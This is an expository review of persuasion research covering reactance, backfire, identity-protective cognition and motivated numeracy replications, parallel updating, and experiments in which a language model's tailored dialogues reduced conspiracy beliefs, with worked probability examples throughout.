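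Sometimes a forceful message makes people feel more pressured without making them angrier or more inclined to argue back. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* reports an experiment on organ donation with 1,350 people. Among those who read about the benefits of donating, the forceful version raised the average threat score from 2.03 to 2.25, but anger barely changed (1.81 and 1.82) and counterarguing did not rise (2.44 and 2.41). The pattern was the same among people who read about the costs of not donating.

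### Weaker persuasion and the boomerang

Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a press release about Li and Shi's meta-analysis, claims that forceful language drives audiences "to do the exact opposite of what is requested". The correlations in the meta-analysis don't show this, because anger can go with weaker persuasion even when nobody moves away from the message. For example, calm readers might move half a point towards it and angry readers only a tenth of a point.

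To show a boomerang, an experimenter needs a comparison group that received no message, as in the definition of hardening. The Covid-19 and organ-donation experiments compared only different versions of a message, so they could not show one. The same problem affects a well-known result from 1991, in which students drank more after a forceful anti-drinking message than after a mild one. The forceful message may have increased drinking, or it may have reduced drinking by less than the mild one did.

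The calculation above also suggests why boomerangs should be unusual. An argument hardens opinion on average only if the reactance it provokes outweighs its persuasive effect. If a mildly worded message moves people 0.09 SD towards its position and forceful wording reduces that shift by 0.09 SD, the forceful version leaves average opinion unchanged. Even a small reduction can therefore cancel the effect of a weak message.

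Climate change is a good test because researchers have measured both reactance and final opinion. The messages they tested tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. A 2019 study of climate sceptics (by a different Ma from the author of the health meta-analysis) found that such a message provoked reactance among Republicans and independents, and that this reactance was associated with less support for climate policy. Other researchers replied that the messages cause no reactance. Chinn and Hart found reactance again in 2021, mainly among Republicans, and warned that the messages might entrench opposition.

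None of them had settled whether the messages did harm overall, since a message can provoke some anger and still persuade. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments on 19,200 Americans. Each experiment had a comparison group that saw no climate message. On average, the consensus messages moved attitudes 0.09 SD towards the scientists' position. The table shows this effect by political group, alongside the effects of other kinds of climate message.

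| Group | Consensus messages (SD) | Other climate messages (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The estimate for conservatives is small but positive, and it is not statistically significantly different from the one for liberals. Twenty samples are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the results varied enough that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from −0.06 to 0.19 among conservatives. An occasional slightly negative result is therefore unsurprising, but on average the messages did not harden conservatives' views. Rode and colleagues concluded that reactance is part of how people normally resist unwelcome information, not the cause of a backfire.

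Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, found a similar combination of irritation and agreement. They randomly showed 4,013 British adults a cartoon about eating less sugar, one about sunscreen or one about earthquakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means disagreeing that the video was annoying or prompted negative thoughts, reactance averaged about 2.0 for the sugar video, 1.8 for sunscreen and 1.6 for earthquakes. Viewers of the sugar video rated its recommendations about 4.2 out of 5. Each group rated only the video it had seen, so the experiment can't show how much the sugar video changed anyone's mind, but it does show that a video can provoke more reactance than others and still provoke very little.

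Studies find boomerang effects much less often than popular versions of reactance theory suggest. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they occur, because most experiments on wording leave out a control group that receives no message.

### Telling people that the choice is theirs

If people resist because they feel a loss of freedom, reminding them that they are free to choose should reduce the resistance. Experimenters have tested this by adding a short ending to a message, such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Such an ending made a message about exercise seem less threatening to college students. It helped a message about recycling only when the wording was forceful, and it made no difference in radio advertisements for organ donation. Reynolds-Tylus points out that the radio ending had fewer than ten words and the earlier ones more than fifty, though this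 is only one of several differences. Rosenberg and colleagues note that these endings can be counterproductive after a mild message.

Adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request has a stronger record. O'Keefe and Hoeken put its average effect at *r* = .175, across 42 comparisons with 22,233 participants. That is one of the larger effects in their collection, although a new study could find anything from no effect to one twice as large. But agreeing to a request is different from accepting a claim. A researcher might come to a second talk because the invitation was polite and still disagree with everything said there.

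Offering a choice between actions also reduces reactance. Students felt less pressure from a skin-cancer message that offered a choice of sunscreen or protective clothing than from one that mentioned only one. *Effects of freedom restoration* tested freedom-restoring wording outside the English-speaking West, and *Effects of freedom restoration, language variety, and issue type* reports an indirect effect on what people intended to do.

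Other remedies have had mixed results. Warning people that they may feel pressured reduced reactance in one study, but when the same research group tried to replicate this, the warning worked only for mildly worded messages. Hachaturyan and colleagues hoped that a child narrator would seem less threatening than a doctor, but reactance was about the same for both, and viewers considered the doctor more expert. In the Covid-19 experiment, people who found the joke funny felt less reactance, but the joke also provoked reactance regardless of how funny people found it, and this second effect was nearly twice as large.

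Stories seem more promising. Students who watched a television drama about teenage pregnancy perceived less intent to persuade than those who watched a factual programme, and students who perceived less intent also felt less reactance. The remedies are generally easy to use and often reduce the feeling of pressure, but the evidence that they change what people believe is much weaker.

### Who took part, and what the studies asked them

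Most of this research is about health topics such as drinking, smoking and vaccination, and many participants were students. The theory has some support elsewhere. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (2025) tested it on people who were asking for and giving advice, and the proposed sequence of threat and reactance fitted the answers of 955 people better than the alternatives did. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) tested images in environmental appeals in two experiments, with 240 and 259 people. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every appeal, whatever its images, so part of what looks like a reaction to style may be a reaction to the subject.

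Those environmental experiments measured how effective people thought the appeal was. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, reactance predicted lower ratings in every condition, but these ratings don't show whether anyone's view changed. Many other studies measure what people intend to do, often minutes after they have read the message. Some follow people for longer. In the study of the television drama, students who had felt more reactance still had weaker intentions to practise safer sex two weeks later.

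It is also unclear how far the results apply to a talk. Hong Kong Baptist University reports that written messages provoked more reactance than richer formats such as video, and that people resisted more when a message was about something they do repeatedly. A speaker can argue that AI could be dangerous without telling listeners to do anything, but a request to stop a line of research concerns something they do every working day.

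## The claim that people defend their group's beliefs

Backfire and reactance describe how one person responds to one message. Neither explains why beliefs about unrelated risks tend to occur together. In the United States, someone who doubts that gun laws reduce crime is more likely than other people to doubt that fossil fuels are warming the planet, although hardly any evidence bears on both questions. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale University, and his colleagues have proposed that people hold such beliefs partly as members of a group, and that they interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with that group.

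If that is right, neither better evidence nor gentler wording would help much.

### Values and perceptions of risk

Cultural cognition is the tendency for people's perceptions of risk to follow the values of their groups. Kahan and his colleagues measure those values on two scales by asking people how far they agree with a series of statements.

The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale uses 13 statements to measure how people feel about ranks and authority. For example, agreeing that criminals and welfare cheats get all the breaks at the average citizen's expense counts towards hierarchy. The individualism–communitarianism scale uses 17 statements to measure how people feel about solidarity and obligations to the group. Agreeing that people who succeed in business may enjoy their wealth as they like counts towards individualism. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Motivated numeracy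 and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that a person can want both steep hierarchies and strong communal obligations, a combination that a single left–right scale hides.

According to Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, most American disputes about environmental and technological risks, as well as the dispute about guns, divide people with hierarchical and individualist values from people with egalitarian and communitarian ones. Many disputes about public health do not divide people this way. Hierarchical individualists lean conservative and egalitarian communitarians lean liberal, but people with strong values of either kind are not usually very partisan.

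The statement about welfare cheats is itself a political opinion, so when the scales predict someone's view of gun laws, one political opinion is partly predicting another. The correlation also doesn't show that people are defending their group's beliefs, because people with similar values may end up with similar beliefs by reading the same newspapers and trusting the same experts.

### Why agreeing with one's group could be rational

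Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to identity-protective cognition, in which people reason in ways that defend their standing in a group. They class it as motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want instead of the most accurate one.

They argue that defending the group's beliefs is rational because an ordinary citizen loses far less by being wrong about the world than by disagreeing with friends. Suppose one citizen's opinion has a one in 100 million chance of changing national climate policy, and the right policy is worth $10,000 to that citizen. Being right is then worth a hundredth of a cent. (These figures are only an illustration, but any realistic ones would give a tiny amount.) Someone who takes the wrong side among neighbours and colleagues, however, may lose their trust, and sometimes even work. So it makes sense for each individual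 to attend to the evidence that supports the group's view. If everyone does this, policy no longer follows the evidence, which can be disastrous for the country, but no individual can fix that by thinking differently.

The theory applies only when a belief has become a sign of membership in a group, which Kahan and colleagues stress is rare. Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether phone radiation is dangerous. On such questions, Kahan and colleagues expect people with more scientific understanding to use it to get closer to the truth.

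However, the argument from rationality only explains why people would say what their friends say, not why they would believe it. A private doubt does them no harm if nobody hears about it. Kahan and colleagues can reply that believing is easier than pretending for years. But experimenters still have to find out whether people really misread unwelcome evidence or only decline to admit what it shows.

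### The motivated numeracy experiment

Kahan and colleagues designed an experiment to test their theory against the more familiar one that the public disagrees about risks because many people reason badly about science. If poor reasoning is the cause, people who are good with numbers should disagree less about what a set of numbers shows. But they might disagree more if people reason to protect their identity, since they are better able to defend their side.

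In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers. On average people got 3.7 of the nine questions right. Each person also read about one fictional experiment. Some read that researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes, which sometimes get better or worse on their own, by giving it to one group of patients and not to another. Two weeks later the researchers counted how many patients had improved:

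| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants then had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

Most people look at the 223 in the corner and notice that it is much bigger than the 75 beside it, or than the 107 below it. Either comparison suggests that the cream works. But far more patients used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between the two rates of improvement:

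- with the cream, 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8%
- without the cream, 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6%

Patients who used the cream were less likely to improve, so the right answer is that it made them more likely to get worse. Other participants saw the same four numbers with the two column headings swapped, so the cream looks harmful at a glance but the correct answer is that it helped.

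The remaining participants saw these numbers in a story about gun control. The rows now stood for cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public and cities that had not, and the columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen or risen. There were therefore four versions:

| Topic | Heading above the 223 | Quick reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | Rash got better | The cream helps | The cream harms |
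| Skin cream | Rash got worse | The cream harms | The cream helps |
| Gun ban | Crime fell | The ban cuts crime | The ban raises crime |
| Gun ban | Crime rose | The ban raises crime | The ban cuts crime |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, but in the gun versions people care about the answer. A supporter of gun control who glances at the table in the third version can wrongly conclude that the ban cuts crime and be satisfied with that answer. An opponent who sees the same table has a reason to look again, but looking again only helps someone who can work out the rates. Kahan and colleagues therefore expected numerate people to be the most divided.

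Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. When the numbers were about the skin cream, participants' politics made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, but their numeracy did. Of those who scored in about the top tenth on the numeracy test, 75% got the answer right. When the same numbers were about guns, only 57% of top scorers did.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who got three answers right on the numeracy test with people who got seven right. Among the less numerate, people whose politics fitted the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics fitted the wrong one. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points. Higher numeracy increased conservatives' chance of finding the right answer by 21 points when the table showed that the ban raised crime, and liberals' chance by 32 points when it showed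 that the ban cut crime. When the right answer was unwelcome, the increase was 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

They argue from these figures that people did not simply tick the answer they liked, because then the least numerate would have done as well as the most numerate whenever the right answer suited them. This partly fills the gap in the argument from rationality, since it suggests that people did some reasoning about the table rather than only declaring a side.

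The most surprising part of the result, the 20-point difference between the two gaps, is also the least certain. Its margin of error is 16 points either way, so the difference could be as small as 4. If each version went to a quarter of the sample, only about 55 of the top scorers saw a gun table, or roughly 14 for each combination of party and version. The model uses everybody's answers, but its estimate for very numerate people depends heavily on how the researchers chose to describe the relationship between numeracy and accuracy.

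### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Most later experiments have also found that people read the table better when the right answer suits their politics, but most have not found that more numerate people are more divided.

Connor and colleagues list four early successes: a repeat by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 people, one by Washburn and Skitka with 1,347 people on issues including health care and same-sex marriage, three gun studies by Khanna and Sood, and an Australian experiment by Nurse and Grant with 504 people on climate change. A later count in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) is much less favourable, with one success by an independent team (the Australian one), six failures and three mixed results. It omits the studies by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, so the tally depends on which studies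 are included. The nine failed or mixed studies are also not wholly independent, since four of them share two authors.

The first notable failure to replicate the effect led to a dispute about what counts as a replication. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported that they had "failed to replicate" it, although they did find motivated reasoning in general. They had recruited 66 students, 1% of them conservative, and gave each student several problems instead of one. Kahan objected that the sample was too small and lopsided to test his finding, and that they had changed the design.

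Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's website, explains that giving each student more problems makes it easier to detect differences between the problems but does not make up for a shortage of conservatives or of people who are bad with numbers. That shortage matters because the effect is a difference between kinds of people. *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, prints the emails between the two sides. Sloman granted that the study could have had more people and more conservatives, but he stood by the report and said that the students had shown the opposite pattern, not just noise. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Gelman sided with Kahan on that point, and I think he was right.

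Kahan's complaint applies less to Connor and colleagues, who tested 746 people, mostly British, with a table about whether stricter border checks reduced radicalisation among immigrants. People with egalitarian or communitarian values became less likely to answer correctly when the table showed that strict checks worked, and the reverse held for people with hierarchical or individualist values. The researchers found no sign that numerate people were either more or less divided than others. But they ran out of money before reaching their target of 1,600 people. They also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic first, and their numeracy test was too easy to distinguish very numerate people from competent ones (the average score was 5.37 out of 7).

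Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden ran an experiment with 1,015 adults, using a table about crime in Norwegian communities that had or had not taken in refugees. The main comparison was between people who thought of themselves mainly as Swedes and people who thought of themselves mainly as world citizens, and it left out those with a neutral identity. When the table showed that crime had risen with the arrival of refugees, 69.3% of the "Swedes" and 50.5% of the "world citizens" read it correctly. When it showed that crime had fallen, 42.1% and 62.1% did. These gaps are large, but they did not grow with numeracy. More numerate people were right more often whether or not the answer suited them, and there were weak signs that they were less biased.

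Kahan could still object that findings about refugees in Sweden may not apply to guns in the United States. Persson and colleagues tested 3,000 people, a large enough sample, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and did not find that numeracy generally widened the political gap. Stagnaro and colleagues classify those results as mixed.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, another team promised people rewards for accurate answers, which bears on whether people misread the table or only misreport it. Khanna and Sood had announced rewards after people saw the numbers, when the money could mainly affect what they chose to say. The pandemic team announced them beforehand, when the money could also make people read the table more carefully, and expected this to reduce the bias. Stagnaro and colleagues include this experiment among those that failed to reproduce motivated numeracy.

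Stagnaro and colleagues designed a test to answer Kahan's objections. They used a panel that represents the American population and checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. In January 2022, 2,355 people from this panel read a table with the original numbers about one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

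People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer fitted their political identity. Numeracy also improved accuracy, by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer fitted or not. On gun control, the result leaned in the opposite direction from the original 2013 study. An answer that fitted people's identity raised accuracy by 19 points among those below the middle of the numeracy scale and by only 2 points among those above it, although the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant. Only taxes showed a pattern like the one in 2013, and it was not significant either.

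With about 470 people on each topic, the results for any single topic are rough. Together, though, they are much better evidence than the original experiment on whether numeracy increases division, and they indicate that it does not. They also give good support to the smaller claim that people read welcome data more accurately.

### Whether identity causes the bias

Even that smaller claim may not show what Kahan and colleagues thought it did. *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that many of these experiments confound people's political identity with their prior beliefs about the facts. Experimenters can randomly assign which table people see, but not which party they belong to. Republicans and Democrats differ both in their loyalties and in what they already believed about guns, so a gap between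 them could come from either.

Prior beliefs can produce the gap without any wish to protect anything. Imagine two people who only want the right answer, and whose quick reading of such a table is correct 70% of the time. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that a study of gun bans will find that they cut crime, and Ben thinks there is only a 20% chance. Both glance at a table and get the impression that the ban raised crime. By the ordinary rules of probability, Anna should now think that her impression is right with probability

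(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 ÷ 0.38 = 37%

and Ben should think that his is right with probability

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62 = 90%.

So Anna sensibly checks her reading, as anyone would recheck a sum that put a bedroom's width at 400 metres, and Ben sensibly doesn't check his. If the quick reading was wrong, Anna will find the mistake, provided she can work out the rates. A group of people like Anna and Ben would therefore show a political divide, and the divide could be widest among those who are good with numbers, which is the pattern Kahan and colleagues reported.

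There is a hint of this in their own data. Whatever their politics, people were more likely to get the gun problem right when it showed that the ban raised crime, by about 26 percentage points for someone of average politics and numeracy. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected a gun ban to be ineffective. An expectation that liberals and conservatives share is a prior belief and does not mark which group someone belongs to.

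In Yu and Opfer (2024), *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, the experimenters asked 1,000 Americans about their politics and, before showing them any data, whether they thought that gun control (or a new skin cream) would make matters better or worse. Numeracy did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives overall. It did widen the gap between people whose prior opinion agreed with the data and people whose opinion didn't, and this happened for the skin cream as well as for guns, even though people's standing among their friends doesn't depend on what they think of a skin cream.

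That result is telling, but the experiment has problems. Yu and Opfer did this analysis only after their planned one found nothing, and they registered their plan after analysing part of the data. In two of the four versions, the more numerate people were more often wrong, which neither theory predicts and which may mean that people did not answer carefully. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also reports that people favoured evidence consistent with their attitudes, but its results on whether numeracy changes the direction of this bias were inconclusive.

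The best evidence that identity matters apart from prior beliefs comes from Stagnaro and colleagues, two of whom had raised the objection. When they adjusted for people's prior beliefs, the advantage of a congenial answer fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, which suggests that prior beliefs cannot explain much of it. But surveys measure prior beliefs imperfectly, and whatever they miss can still show up as an effect of politics. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin and colleagues argue more generally that the standard designs often undermine the claim that a political motive caused the reasoning. To show that it did, a researcher would have to vary the motive without changing the beliefs.

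*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) goes further with a philosophical criticism. It reconstructs the mechanism step by step and concludes that it does not involve motivated reasoning. Partisans who dislike the quick answer have an incentive to do the calculation, and when they do it, they do it properly. On this reading, identity affects how much effort people make but does not bias how they weigh the evidence. Kahan and colleagues could accept this description and still say that people who make the effort only when an answer is unwelcome will end up with biased beliefs.

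Defenders of the theory can also reply to Tappin and colleagues that people may have acquired their prior beliefs over the years by protecting their place in a group. That may well be true, but a ten-minute experiment cannot show it. The reply also turns the theory into a claim about how people form opinions in the first place, which explains much less about how they respond to one new argument.

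None of these experiments measured hardening, since participants said what a table showed and not what they believed about guns or refugees afterwards.

### Self-affirmation and other remedies

If people reject evidence because it threatens their place in a group, making them feel more secure should help. Psychologists do this with self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something else they value about themselves, often by writing a few sentences about it. Kahan and colleagues suggested a way to overcome identity-protective reasoning, which Connor and colleagues traced back to this technique.

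Connor and colleagues were not hopeful about self-affirmation, which they associate with research on stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group. That research has not been replicating well. Its poor results don't show whether self-affirmation reduces biased readings of evidence, and they say that this needs further research. They were more interested in encouraging people to take pride in being accurate, so that a lazy reading would itself threaten their identity, but that proposal is also untested. In their own experiment, people did about equally well after ten minutes of research on a debate website as after ten minutes of ordinary searching, but no group skipped the research, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped.

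Kahan and colleagues put more weight on prevention. They want communicators to keep questions of fact from becoming symbols of group loyalty, because once that happens, more education or information will not end the dispute.

The size of the bias limits what any of these remedies could achieve. In the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, removing the whole effect of identity would have raised accuracy on unwelcome tables by about nine points. Yu and Opfer got a larger gain, from 43% to 56% right answers, by drawing the same data on a pair of number lines so that people could compare the two proportions by eye. The number lines helped about as much with the skin cream data as with the gun control data.

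## The claim that people follow the evidence and outreach fails for ordinary reasons

Backfire, reactance and identity-protective cognition all explain failed outreach by the audience's resistance. The rival account is that most people move a little towards the information they receive, even when they dislike it. On this account, outreach disappoints because few people hear the message, and its effect on those who do is small and fades. Much of the evidence so far fits this account, since people who opposed a message usually ended up slightly closer to it than a comparison group.

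### Parallel updating

Coppock (2022) makes the fullest case for this account in *Persuasion in Parallel*. A draft of the book, Coppock (2021), covers 23 survey experiments on subjects such as trade, immigration and drone strikes. Coppock ran some of them and repeated or reanalysed others. He concludes that parallel updating is the norm, meaning that people with opposed views move in the same direction, by similar amounts, after receiving the same information. If Democrats and Republicans begin 40 points apart on a policy and both read an argument for it, both become a little more favourable and remain about 40 points apart.

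Coppock claims that information does not move one group towards a position and another away from it. One experiment that clearly found such a split would refute this as a universal rule. None of his did, though he accepts that backlash has probably happened elsewhere. He does not claim that a message affects everyone identically, since a large enough experiment will nearly always find some difference between groups. By information he means facts and arguments. He excludes cues about which party supports a policy, which can push people in opposite directions.

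Coppock illustrates the finding with an experiment on a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president. Paul argued in 1,000 words for replacing the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. Coppock calls the article a little punchy and short of strong evidence, and therefore a good example of real political writing. He and his colleagues randomly chose who read it, then asked everyone to rate their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. The participants were 860 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 518 policy professionals, including political staff, journalists and lawyers. Ten days later, the researchers asked everyone again.

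The table gives the effect of reading the article in points on that scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Immediately | Ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Republicans | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.91 (0.22) |
| Mechanical Turk, Democrats | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.15) |
| Policy professionals, Republicans | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.25) |
| Policy professionals, Democrats | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.13 (0.20) |

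All eight numbers are positive, so no group moved away from Paul on average. But "similar amounts" overstates the similarity between the first two rows. Republicans on Mechanical Turk moved twice as far as Democrats, and the difference of 0.59 points is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both groups moved towards Paul's position, but the article left them further apart. Some Republicans may have been responding to his party, which the article mentioned.

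Among professionals who had not read the article, about 2.5 points separated the two parties, compared with a little over one point on Mechanical Turk. The article also shifted the professionals' views only about half as much. Its effect on Democratic professionals is not distinguishable from zero, but the margin of error rules out an average backlash of much more than a tenth of a point. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* lists ten corrections to the published study that do not change its conclusions.

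Opinion polls often show a similar pattern over longer periods. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 25 of the groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, by 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. Abortion is a clear exception. Supporters of the two parties held nearly identical views on it in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved apart since. Coppock warns that neither trend proves much about persuasion. The two parties' supporters may have heard different messages, and some people may have changed party to match their views on abortion.

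### How large the effects are and how long they last

Coppock estimates that an article, a video advertisement or a short summary of research typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, or 0.1 SD. He thinks a much larger effect would be surprising, because people would then change their minds with every advertisement they saw. A study needs about 1,570 people in each group to detect an effect this small reliably, so a survey of forty listeners would probably miss it.

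A third to a half of the original effect typically remains after ten days. In the one study where Coppock followed people for 30 days, the effect shrank during the first ten days and then held steady.

Later evidence on longer periods is less encouraging. Coppock and other researchers ran eight experiments on fact-checks with 17,629 people during the 2020 American election. They first reported that half of the effect on people's beliefs was still detectable after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects the share remaining to 48.9% after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks, and the second figure is not distinguishable from zero. Five of the six fact-checks in the longer follow-up had no detectable effect by then. The effect of the sixth, about a remark attributed to Donald Trump on separating migrant children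 from their families, had hardly faded.

The fact-checks also changed people's factual beliefs roughly thirteen times as much as they changed feelings about the politicians and institutions involved. So someone can accept a correction and still dislike the same politicians as much as before.

### How disagreement survives persuasion

Arguments can persuade people on both sides and still leave most disagreement in place if their effects are small and fade. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another support a policy, and everyone reads a good argument for it. Support rises by five points in each group, to 35% and 75%. Ten days later only two of those points remain, so support is 32% and 72%, and the gap is still 40 points.

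In practice, few people read any particular argument. If one person in ten sees this one, overall support after ten days is 0.2 points higher, which is too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect. Opponents of the policy also make arguments, and some of the same people hear those.

People also choose what to read. In another part of their study, Taber and Lodge let students pick arguments by source, and those who opposed gun control tended to pick the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party. The students then appeared to become more extreme. Coppock (2019), in an earlier draft of his book, points out that they may simply have been persuaded by the mostly one-sided arguments they chose, which would not require any defensive reasoning.

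According to Coppock, a 2010 experiment supports this explanation. Researchers randomly varied how much unwelcome information each person came across. Small amounts had no detectable effect, and larger amounts moved people towards the information. The researchers thought that people resisted until they reached a tipping point, but Coppock thinks it is simpler to suppose that more information has more effect.

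Changing one of a person's opinions also tends not to change related ones. Coppock and Green found this for messages that did change the opinion they targeted, and the finding holds after the corrections in *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*. A person might come to accept one argument for a policy and still reject everything else its supporters believe.

Finally, outreach can look like a failure when it has succeeded a little, because people can be furious with a messenger and still be persuaded of something. Coppock illustrates this with a hypothetical progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a border wall. Her liking for him falls from 90 to 8 out of 100, but his argument also draws her attention to some security problems, and her support for border measures other than a wall rises from 20 to 25.

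### Arguments tailored to the listener

Committed believers in conspiracy theories are a harder test for the rival account than newspaper readers. Many psychologists have thought that people believe these theories because doing so makes them feel in control or special. If so, evidence should not change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because they were too general. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons.

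To tailor the rebuttal, they used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, which is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, in their own words, with the evidence that convinced them.
2. The program summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Costello and colleagues kept only people above the midpoint.
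3. A randomly chosen 60% exchanged three rounds of messages with the program, which had instructions to persuade them using the reasons they had given. The rest talked with it about something unrelated.
4. Everyone rated the same sentence again.

The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. After the first experiment's conversations, 27.4% of believers were below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. Belief had not risen significantly ten days or two months later. Even if the 14% of people who missed the follow-up had returned to their original level of belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

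These effects are many times the usual 0.1 SD. The first is 1.15 SD, partly because everyone began above 50, so their answers varied less than those of a sample of the whole public would. The conversation also dealt with each person's own reasons, and there is a great deal of evidence to cite about well-known conspiracy theories. A speaker arguing about an uncertain future has less evidence to cite.

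The effect was smaller among people more committed to the theory, but it did not reverse. Among those who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the comparison group, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 11.4. It fell by 10.6 points among those who believed in fraud in the 2020 presidential election, a belief closely tied to party loyalty. People with less trust in institutions or AI also changed their beliefs less, as one would expect if they gave the evidence less weight.

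In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the published study. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their rules for excluding people inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Their summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis and may shift slightly.

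Independent evidence matters more here than the correction. Brendan Nyhan, whose experiments with Reifler made the backfire effect famous, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the chatbot paper's result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Other experiments have examined why the conversations work. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of them with 1,297 people, and the effect held up in most. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested, with 955 people, whether the program's messages would work equally well if people believed a human had written them. They did, according to Dolan (2025) in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, which makes it less likely that people gave way only because a machine seemed neutral or all-knowing. People who felt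 persuaded mostly credited the program's use of evidence, according to a preprint quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. That is weaker support, since people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

The approach also works on beliefs that seem hard to change. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) found that it reduced beliefs with deep religious and ethnic roots. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a test with 1,514 Americans in the days after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and shortly after the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations could counter conspiracy theories about these events even when little was known about them.

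### When moving away is reasonable

So far, following the evidence has meant moving towards the message, but a careful listener can reasonably believe a claim less after hearing an argument for it.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that some risk is real, and goes to a talk by someone who believes in it. The researcher expects that if the risk were real, its advocates would probably have found good evidence by now, so the chance of hearing a weak case would be only 20%. If the risk is not real, the researcher puts that chance at 70%. The speaker's case turns out to be weak.

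Now imagine 1,000 such claims. The risk is real in 50 of them, and 10 of those 50 come with a weak case. It is not real in the other 950, and 665 of those come with a weak case. The researcher has heard a weak case, so only those 675 claims matter, and the risk is real in 10 of them:

10 ÷ (10 + 665) = 1.5%

The estimate has fallen from 5% to about 1.5%. A strong case would have raised it to about 12% (40 ÷ 325), since on the same assumptions 40 of the 50 real risks and 285 of the 950 others come with one.

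This researcher would count as hardened by any of the measures in the experiments, since somebody who skipped the talk would still be at 5%. Yet nobody in the example became defensive or angry, or worried about what colleagues would think. The researcher's estimate fell because they believed the speaker would have presented a strong case if there were one. If the speaker were a nervous student who had read one article, a weak talk would be about as likely whether or not a strong case existed, and the estimate should barely change.

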